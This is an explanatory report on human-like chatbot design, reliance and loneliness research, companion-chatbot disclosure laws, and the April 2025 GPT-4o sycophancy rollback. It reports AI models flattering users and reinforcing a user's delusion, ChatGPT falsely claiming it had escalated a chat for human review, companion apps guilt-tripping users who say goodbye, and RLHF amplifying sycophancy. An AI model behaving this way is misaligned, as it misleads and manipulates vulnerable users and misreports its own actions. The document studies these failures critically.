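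This replaces a more complicated account that is still being repeated. In the first version, from March 2025, the researchers wrote that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that the advantage faded with heavy use. 404 Media has repeated the finding that some kinds of use "initially appeared beneficial" against loneliness. The estimated differences were small (0.04 and 0.03 for loneliness with the neutral and engaging voices, 0.07 and 0.11 for dependence), and the analysis was weakened by adjusting for people's minutes of daily use, which the assigned mode affected. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. A text user who spent six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for that group, while an engaging-voice user who did so was typical. Comparing the two loses some of the protection that random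 assignment provides.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is also hard to interpret. More time with ChatGPT may have made people lonelier, or people going through a lonely month may have used it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one changed people's loneliness.

The trial also doesn't show that an engaging voice is harmless. Participants averaged about five minutes a day on ChatGPT and scored an average of only 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence after the first week, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for hours could respond differently. But the trial gives teams a reason not to treat minutes of use as a sign of success, because the people who used ChatGPT most also fared worst.

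### Seeing intelligence and seeing feelings

None of these outcomes is over-reliance. The usual argument for removing human-like cues is based on the assumption that people will defer less to a chatbot they see as less human. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined that link among 410 US adults.

Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

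People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, and the correlation was strong. Those who thought it had a greater capacity for experience took its advice slightly less often. Belief that ChatGPT was conscious was also weakly negatively correlated with taking its advice (r = −0.10), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive correlation. But people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), so a team that relied on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that they took its advice more often.

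Most participants attributed few feelings to ChatGPT. Their average rating was 12 out of 100 for experience and 59 for intelligence. Removing "I'm so happy for you" from an answer therefore targets a belief that few of them held strongly. It leaves in place the belief that ChatGPT is intelligent, which was associated with taking its advice.

Taking advice was also not the same as over-relying on it in this study. Participants were right 62.7% of the time on their own and the advice was right 62.5% of the time, so when the two disagreed, each was right about equally often. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements and ended with 63.1% accuracy, which was not a significant improvement. These averages imply that when advice contradicted them, they followed about 60% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice, so they hardly told the two apart. If a rewrite had made ChatGPT seem less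 intelligent, they would probably have taken less of both.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found a partly similar result in more than 2,000 interactions. People trusted a model more when they found it competent, found it warm or thought it grasped their point of view, but only the last two were linked to seeing it as more human. The link between warmth and trust seems to conflict with Colombatto and colleagues' result, but the two studies may measure different things. People could say they trust a warm chatbot and still take factual advice mainly from one they think is clever.

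Both studies are correlational, and neither tested rewritten answers, but they suggest that the same edits could reduce anthropomorphism and increase over-reliance. A formal tone, fewer visible mistakes and the absence of "maybe" could make an answer look more competent. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought of mistakes as human, and a reader who expects machines not to make them may check a machine-like answer less carefully.

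### Text that looks like thinking

Some chatbots show their working before or alongside an answer. This working comes from the chain of thought, which is text that a model generates before its final output and that often makes the output more accurate. Users may see the whole chain of thought, a summary written by a smaller model, or only a label such as "reflecting" or "planning".

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that displaying a model's reasoning encourages people to defer to it. The text resembles a person working through a problem, even though it may not match the process that produced the answer. This makes the system look capable of taking over a judgement, but whether people let it do so also depends on whether they think it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues point out that we wouldn't ask most people to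 work out a drug dose, even though people can obviously think. They therefore call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Its emphasis on perceived expertise fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding about intelligence. Its claim that deference works through anthropomorphism is less convincing as a general account, since pilots and drivers have deferred to automation that nobody thought had a mind. Lack and colleagues' recommendation is also stronger than their argument supports. They want to discourage people from asking models for reasons, and to have AI literacy courses warn against it, although they accept that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

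An older robot experiment offers tentative support for the same conclusion. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021), people worked with a robot that talked to itself aloud. Afterwards, they trusted the robot more and saw it as more human-like. The results were preliminary, and comparing the same people before and after can't separate the effect of the self-talk from that of getting to know the robot.

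Showing a chatbot's reasoning can also help users. A line such as "Assuming the tenancy is in England" lets a tenant in Scotland see that the answer may not apply. A team can keep this benefit and make the chatbot sound less human by listing the assumptions and sources under the answer and replacing a label such as "Thinking" with "Generating answer".

### Reasons to keep some human-like cues

Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants found human-like answers more natural and easier to work with. People don't have to learn commands to use a conversational system, and someone who can't see the screen or type can use a system by voice. In a series of experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, companion chatbots also reduced momentary loneliness over a day and a week.

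A chatbot can be accessible and easy to use without claiming human experiences such as a childhood or heartbreak. It can use friendly, everyday language without saying that it cares about its user, just as a screen reader speaks aloud without saying so.

Comfort is the harder case, because some of it may come from the human impression that a team wants to avoid. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* reports on experiments in which over 6,000 people received AI-generated responses. Those who thought a human had written the responses felt better and found them more empathetic. A company can't provide that extra comfort without misleading users. Seitz argues that healthcare chatbots can seem inauthentic when they claim to share a user's feelings, and that practical support fits what people expect from a computer. Li, a researcher interviewed by 404 Media,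 accepts that AI can ease negative feelings but says it should not be designed to replace human connection.

Even brief relief from loneliness has value, which is a good reason not to remove warmth from every companion product. But a team can often write answers that acknowledge a person's situation without implying that the chatbot shares it. For example, "Many people find it hard to sleep after a death in the family" is true and may reassure someone who is grieving. Even this kind of reassurance would usually be out of place in a tax calculator.

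### Putting the rules into a product

In 1993 Ben Shneiderman published a style guide that advised against using "I", or verbs such as "know" and "think", for computers. Glaese and colleagues wrote a more recent set of rules in 2022, which DeVrio and colleagues summarise as "no body, no relationships, no opinions or emotions, not human". A team can start from that list, then decide how to handle stylistic cues.

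A system prompt is the quickest place to add the rules, and each rule works better if it describes what to write instead. "Do not mention personal experience" might remove a useful example, so the prompt could continue, "If an example would help, describe a typical case and label it as an example." A rule for uncertainty could read, "State which facts are uncertain and what would settle them, without writing 'I feel' or 'I think'." Banning "I" entirely is riskier, because the replacement can be worse. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants changed "I am not allowed" to "One is not allowed", which is stiffer and hides whose restriction it is.

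The team can write pairs of training answers that differ only in their human-like cues. Both versions should contain the same facts, steps and warnings and be about equally long, or the model may learn to be brief or unhelpful instead. The set should include conversations about grief, long conversations and users who ask whether the chatbot loves them. It also needs cases where "I" is correct, such as a letter that the user will sign. Raters need the same rules, or they may reward the warmer answer each time. Flattery needs separate tests, because an answer that never uses "I" can still praise a bad plan.

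A style guide covers the text people write for the product, including its name, buttons, error messages and status labels. Any rule against self-reference needs an exception for legally required notices, such as New York's reminder that a companion chatbot is not human. Product documentation should describe what the software does and where it fails. "The assistant understands your contracts" could become "The software searches your contracts and drafts a summary, which may leave out clauses". Freire and colleagues note that even "ChatGPT says" can suggest an intentional speaker. However, a manual that avoided every such verb would be tiring to read.

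To score the results, two people can independently mark a sample of answers against the 19 types in the taxonomy. The team should count false claims, such as having a body, a past or a friendship, separately from style, and can reasonably aim for none. If raters find none in 300 randomly chosen answers, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one in about 95% of such samples. Style needs a looser target because readers disagree about what sounds human. Raters should also check that each answer kept its facts, steps and warnings, or the model could get a perfect score by producing almost nothing.

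Software can screen far more answers than people can. Searching for phrases like "I feel" or "in my experience" is easy, but it would miss the Meta chatbot's claim to have an unused air conditioner and would wrongly flag a letter drafted for the user. A second language model may judge more of these cases correctly, provided the team first checks its ratings against those of human raters.

A good score shows that the wording follows the rules. To learn whether the wording affects reliance, the team has to keep the content the same and compare over-reliance and under-reliance under the old and new wording. It should also ask people, in separate questions, how intelligent the chatbot seems and how capable of feeling it seems. If people accept more wrong answers in the new wording, the team should first restore the expressions of doubt that the edits removed.

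## New York's rule that companion chatbots say they are not human

Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, to tell users that they are not talking to a human. This goes further than editing a chatbot's answers to remove claims that it has a childhood or feelings. Supporters hope the reminder will keep people from becoming attached to software. Like a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, it can't help anyone identify a wrong answer.

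### What New York requires

The law is Article 47 of the state's general business law. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an unofficial copy, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. To qualify, the system must remember earlier conversations and preferences to keep the user engaged, ask emotional questions the user did not prompt, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these features with "and", so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings seems to fall outside it, even if users become very attached to it.

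The article also excludes customer-service bots, tools for employees, and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. It is unclear whether the article covers general-purpose assistants, because people use them both to debug code and to talk about a divorce.

*Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator, the company that provides the companion, to give users a "clear and conspicuous" spoken or written notice that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give the notice at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required at most once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Both adults and children must receive it.

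The law doesn't prescribe the notice's wording or define when an interaction stops being continuous. Someone who talks to a companion for seven hours without a break would see the notice at the start, after three hours and after six, but might see it only once if they split those seven hours into fourteen half-hour chats.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, by seeking a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that users can't sue under it. The law also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. According to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul wrote an open letter to AI companies when the law took effect, warning of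 poor social development among young people who turn to AI for friendship.

### California and China

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, limits the reminder mainly to children. According to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), an operator must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft that required the reminders for all users and restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but the legislature dropped both provisions.

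In *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law firm Skadden suggests that companies may want to give the notice even where they think most users already know they are talking to an AI, because California's law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test and injured users can sue. California's narrower rule could therefore produce almost as many notices as New York's.

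California has since replaced the part about minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the new act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), on 10 September 2026. The act, which includes a chapter called "Adam's Law", deletes the three-hour rule and requires notices "periodically during extended interactions", in language suited to a child. By default, a child may use a companion for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, so a three-hour reminder would never appear.

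| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | All users of AI companions | Anyone likely to be misled, and all known minors | Children |
| Repeat notice | At least every three hours | At least every three hours, for known minors | Periodically |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors, and a harmed child or their parent |
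| Amount | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Prosecutors: up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional. Families: actual damages |

The change seems to leave California with no repeat-reminder requirement for children for six months. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* notes that most of its requirements start only on 1 July. A company that already sends these reminders would be sensible to keep them on.

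In October 2026 Hochul signed a second law, Article 48, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the existing reminder requirement in place. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars chatbots from, among other things, suggesting to a child that they are alive, claiming a personal relationship, offering personal opinions or flattering the child. The law covers most conversational AI, not just companions, and a company can't simply take a user's word that they are an adult.

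Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of these categories are vague. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, she asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The rule on memory, for example, bars a chatbot from using information about a child's health that the child gave more than twelve hours earlier. Read literally, it would stop an assistant from taking a child's peanut allergy into account when suggesting recipes a day later.

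China's rules came into force on 15 July 2026. Five agencies issued them jointly, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for children and elderly users among the requirements. These go well beyond telling people they are talking to an AI. Some large platforms responded by removing their companion features, which hurts users who rely on a companion far more than a reminder would.

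### Do users need to be told?

New York Assembly member Alex Bores explained the reasoning behind the reminder in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said people know that they are using an AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human" and react accordingly. The reminder is meant to interrupt that process before it becomes emotional attachment.

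Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) object that users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to a machine. Some confide in it because a machine won't be shocked or tell other people. Reminding isolated people that the chatbot is not human may make them feel more alone, and the reminder could come just after they have disclosed something painful.

Their first point weakens the case for the law less than it seems to, because Bores agrees with it. He expects the reminder to break a habit, not to supply missing information. The two sides disagree about how a reminder in the middle of a conversation affects someone who already knows the chatbot is not human. It might return their attention to the world outside the chat, it might hurt them, or they might dismiss it without reading it.

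Some evidence suggests that people already know chatbots are not human. Colombatto and colleagues surveyed US adults, and most attributed few feelings to ChatGPT. But the survey asked a general sample about a general-purpose assistant. Children might answer differently, as might people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot that has a name and a face.

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) take the objection further in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. They argue that the New York and California laws treat anyone who relates to an AI as confused, and that this discredits people who are not, including many neurodivergent users. Some of these users would otherwise have nobody to talk to. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 users, many protested that they had lost something that mattered to them. Bye and Kuhlmann say that commentators treated these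 accounts as symptoms of dependency when they could have used them to learn what the users valued.

This is a fair warning about how companies and clinicians respond to such users, but it is less persuasive against the New York notice. Bye and Kuhlmann distinguish between warning people about a product and telling them how to interpret their own experience. "You are not communicating with a human" is a warning about the product. The law doesn't require a message like "This relationship isn't real", which would tell users how to interpret their experience. Bye and Kuhlmann also accept that products designed to exploit emotional engagement can cause serious harm, and that companies and regulators have a duty of care.

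Bores offered a theory of how attachment grows, while his critics draw on research into why people confide in chatbots to argue that a reminder might hurt. Neither argument is based on a trial of the reminder itself, and both could be right about different users.

### A watchdog that barks at manipulation

The August 2026 test of a browser tool that warns people of manipulation gives some indirect evidence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed the tool as an animated dog that sits beside the chat. When a separate language model detects one of five patterns, the dog barks and shows a short prompt. The researchers chose a dog partly because a human-like adviser would have added another human-like cue.

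The chatbot made ten scripted attempts to manipulate each participant. While helping to plan a trip, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, with links where participants could check both. At other times it claimed a human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread, then made a suggestion that participants could accept or decline.

Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones. They flagged claims of human experience more often than any other pattern, at 14%, yet followed 73.3% of the suggestions that accompanied those claims. So noticing that a chatbot was pretending to be human did not reliably stop people from following its suggestions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly weaken the effect of a chatbot's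 product promotion. Like New York's notice, these labels are true and always apply, but they don't address any particular message.

Timing seems to have mattered more. Some participants read a briefing on the five patterns before they started, which is roughly when New York's first notice appears. The briefing did not significantly reduce how often they followed the steered suggestions, even when they also had to write an example of a manipulative message. A warning at the moment of manipulation did significantly reduce how often people followed them, but it didn't make people flag more messages or report greater awareness afterwards.

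The experiment measured whether people followed suggestions, not whether they became attached or lonely, and it covered only two tasks with an assistant they had not used before. A briefing about manipulation also differs from a statement that the chatbot is not human. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the briefing. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a notice on a fixed timer will do much to counter what a chatbot says between notices.

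The second reminder, due after three hours, also comes late. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial of 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a single twenty-minute conversation. Some of that advice may have been good, so the figure doesn't measure over-reliance, but it does show that a chatbot can influence a decision long before three hours have passed.

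### Goodbyes and breaks

A company can display every required notice and still make its chatbot hard to leave. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. In around four in ten, the app answered the goodbye with a message meant to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six, a wellbeing app called Flourish, sent no such messages, so developers can build a companion app without them.

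The researchers then tried these tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral reply. The multiple is large partly because someone who receives a plain goodbye has little reason to write again. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so even a company that cares only about revenue has a reason to avoid these tactics.

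New York's reminder does not address such messages. Adam's Law does so more directly. From July 2027, it will require companies in California to take reasonable measures to keep a companion chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. Article 19 of China's rules requires a convenient way to exit, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. An exit button helps less if the chatbot urges the user to stay, so a team should check how the model replies when a user says "goodnight" as well as where the button is.

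Some companies prompt users to take breaks even though no law requires it. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and in July 2026 Anthropic was reported to be testing a similar feature in Claude. Published evidence on how either feature affects users is hard to find. A drop in the time people spend chatting would not show that the reminders help them, because the heavy use associated with worse outcomes in the trial by Fang and colleagues may have been a result of loneliness rather than its cause.

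A break prompt and a usage summary also reach different people. A timer that counts continuous use never interrupts someone who opens the app thirty times a day for five minutes each time. A weekly summary would show that person seventeen and a half hours of use, and it would arrive between conversations. But they would see it only after the week was over, and any badges or comparisons in it could easily become another reason to return.

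### How strong is the evidence on attachment?

The case for reminders depends on the assumption that people become attached to chatbots in a way that harms them. A 2026 review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that they do not show true attachment or addiction. Agreeing with "I would miss my chatbot" and using it every night are much weaker evidence, because a person can do both without losing control over the habit or letting the rest of their life suffer.

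To show addiction, researchers would need evidence that people keep using a companion despite harm they recognise, and that they try to cut down and fail. For attachment, they would look for users who turn to one particular chatbot when distressed and don't accept another in its place. The protests over GPT-4o fit this description of attachment better than most questionnaire answers do, because people objected to losing a specific model while others remained available. But the protesters chose to speak up, so their protests can't show how common such attachment is or whether it harmed them.

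This weakens the argument for repeating a possibly hurtful message to every adult user, because the benefit depends on a condition that researchers have yet to establish. It doesn't show that companions are safe. The argument is stronger for children because they are less likely to understand what a language model is, and because legislators in both states have already chosen to accept some loss of warmth in exchange for caution.

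### Choosing and testing a reminder

A team with users in New York must show the notice at least every three hours, but can do so earlier. A natural pause after two and a half hours is a better time than the three-hour mark, when the user may be describing a bereavement. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded a warning much less often when it appeared at a moment that didn't compete with their main task. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the crisis referral has to come first, because a bare statement that no human is listening would be cruel at that point.

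The safest wording states only the fact, as in "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person", which meets New York's requirement. "I'm only a machine and I can't care about you" adds a rejection that the law doesn't require, and its first-person voice is itself a human-like cue. The notice should therefore come from the interface and look different from the chatbot's messages. Changing its appearance occasionally can keep people noticing it for longer, provided it stays easy to recognise.

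Where no law decides who must see the notice, a team should find out which users are mistaken. It can ask a sample of users who or what writes the replies, and whether a person ever reads them. If 98% answer the first question correctly, repeating the notice will inform very few people. The team may learn more from the second question, since a user can know that software writes the replies and still believe that someone at the company will step in if something goes wrong. That belief is worth correcting, and the correction should say where to find a person who can help.

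Testing for harm takes more people than most interface experiments. Suppose that 2% of users would report a serious setback, such as withdrawing from friends, over four weeks without a reminder, and the team wants to know if a reminder raises this to 3%. The team needs about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 150 in each group, it would expect three setbacks without the reminder and four or five with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

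California's current reminder for minors combines a suggestion to take a break with a statement that the chatbot is not human, so an experiment on the combined message couldn't separate their effects. A better design randomly assigns adult volunteers to four groups that see the break suggestion, the statement, both, or neither. As long as neither message changes the effect of the other, the team can use all 7,600 people, 1,900 in each group, to test each message. In New York the team can't withhold a required notice from anyone, but it can compare different wordings and times for showing it, or run the groups without a notice in a state that doesn't require one.

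The main outcomes should be loneliness and contact with other people, measured before the trial and at the end. The team should also look at what people do just after a notice appears, especially whether they abandon a conversation in which they were asking for help. If the companion gives advice, the team can plant questions with known answers to measure whether the notice changes how much right and wrong advice people accept.

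Averages can hide the harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. If a reminder lowered loneliness by 0.05 points for nine users in ten and raised it by 0.45 points for the tenth, the average change would be zero. Before the trial, the team should decide to report results separately for people who were already lonely or who use the companion to talk about distress, and should recruit enough of them for a meaningful comparison. Some of them should also help write the notice, since they can say how it reads to someone who is lonely or distressed.

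## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the tests that followed

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Sycophancy makes over-reliance more likely because someone who asks such a model about a bad idea gets what looks like independent support for it.

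### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is longer and explains how the company trains and tests its updates, although it gives no test scores. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

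In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like the response. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

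Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were looking mainly at tone and style, and nobody had asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these testers' concerns and released the model.

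The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test measured approval through ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on approval. Users would probably have liked the new version whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. The company changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

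### How rewarding approval produces sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how a slight bias in people's ratings can become a strong bias in a model. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that uses such ratings. An invented example shows the steps:

1. A user states a false belief. Raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects it, and 60% prefer the one that agrees.
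2. A reward model, which learns to predict such choices, gives each answer a score. In the commonly used Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 preference means that the agreeing answer scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.
3. Training moves the chatbot towards high-scoring answers without letting it stray too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability × e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the training.
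4. The odds of agreeing with the false belief are therefore multiplied by e^(0.41β), or 1.5^β.

| Strength of training (β) | Agrees with the false belief, starting from 30% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 59% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 76% | 7.1% |

With enough training, a mild preference among raters makes a chatbot agree with the false belief three times out of four. The last column shows why knowledge protects a model. If the model almost never agreed with the belief at the start, training has little agreement to amplify.

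A reward model can increase sycophancy even if it scores corrections higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, score 3, for an average of 0.3. Light training (β = 0.5) lowers agreement from 30% to 26%, but stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 71%, because the chatbot learns to write the agreeing answers that score 3. A team that tested only the lightly trained version would think it had reduced sycophancy.

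Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting level, which in the first example means a penalty of 0.41. To apply it, a team has to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a user's account of a quarrel. The penalty would also not reduce agreement below the original 30%.

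Their analysis covers ratings that compare two answers, whereas a thumbs-up rates only one, so it doesn't show what happened at OpenAI, but it is consistent with the company's explanation. A signal for correctness can outweigh a bias towards agreement until the team reduces that signal's weight or adds another signal that rewards approval. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up signal, so how much that signal contributed to the problem remains uncertain.

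### What user ratings miss

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to a sycophantic model. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault. The forum had blamed the person who posted, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's verdict or a rewritten response that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

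| Change when the AI took the user's side | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The sycophantic model did better than the other model on every measure a product team normally tracks. Participants called the two models "objective" and "fair" about equally often, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery.

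The second experiment had no balanced model, which limits what the 9% and 13% figures can show. Its comparison model was instructed to call people's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have liked agreement, disliked condemnation, or both. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes provide cleaner evidence of harm because the forum had at least agreed on who was at fault.

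The same tension appears in real use. Sharma and colleagues found high thumbs-up rates for potentially disempowering conversations in a separate set of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had chosen to rate. Where harm seemed to have already occurred, the ratings depended on whether the user had noticed it. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its moral judgements, often with signs of regret, but above average when users had come to believe something false, which most of them still believed.

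In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The Claude ratings suggest that this would help with some harms but not others. Asking users a week later whether a message they sent turned out well could identify messages they regret. Follow-up ratings won't reveal the harm when a user still believes a conspiracy theory, because that user may be more satisfied than ever.

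People who choose to rate a conversation are not typical users, and a rating covers the whole conversation, so these data can't show that users gave a thumbs-up because of the disempowering replies. Training on preferences also doesn't always make replies more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose the best. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. The reward model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it didn't make the problem worse, but it didn't reduce it either.

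### Allan Brooks and a million words of agreement

Withdrawing the April update didn't solve the problem. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced through conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversations ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks was paranoid for around three weeks before he broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

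Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, read the whole exchange with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins after Brooks realised that he had been misled and wanted to report the problem. ChatGPT generated a reply promising to "escalate this conversation internally", and when Brooks questioned this, further replies said that the chat was "marked for human review". These claims were false, because ChatGPT had no way to request a human review and no information about whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. The replies were so insistent that Adler wondered if OpenAI had added the feature, and he asked the company.

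Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological impact on him. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, they sent another generic message encouraging him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. OpenAI could have learned from a thumbs-down that he disliked an answer, but not that he had believed it for weeks.

Adler ran some of OpenAI's classifiers, programs that label messages by type, on part of the conversation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools to detect this behaviour but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety process. It is unclear whether the company was running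 these classifiers on users' conversations at the time.

Another signal was the length of the sessions, which totaled 300 hours over three or four weeks, or 11 to 14 hours a day. Neither signal would be enough alone, since a programmer may use ChatGPT all day, and a classifier for agreement may flag a cheerful chat about a birthday party. A conversation that is very long, nearly always agreeable and full of claims about the user's importance is much rarer.

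A classifier that often flags messages in harmful conversations may flag them just as often in ordinary ones. This uncertainty also applies to a larger study led by Jared Moore at Stanford, which examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Running the same classifier on a random sample of ordinary conversations would show whether that rate is unusually high.

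Adler's proposals follow from the failures he found:

- Give the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features, and regularly test whether it describes them honestly.
- Staff support teams so that a report of psychological harm reaches someone who can act on it.
- Use the safety classifiers the company already has, and connect them to a response.
- Nudge users in very long sessions to start a new chat.

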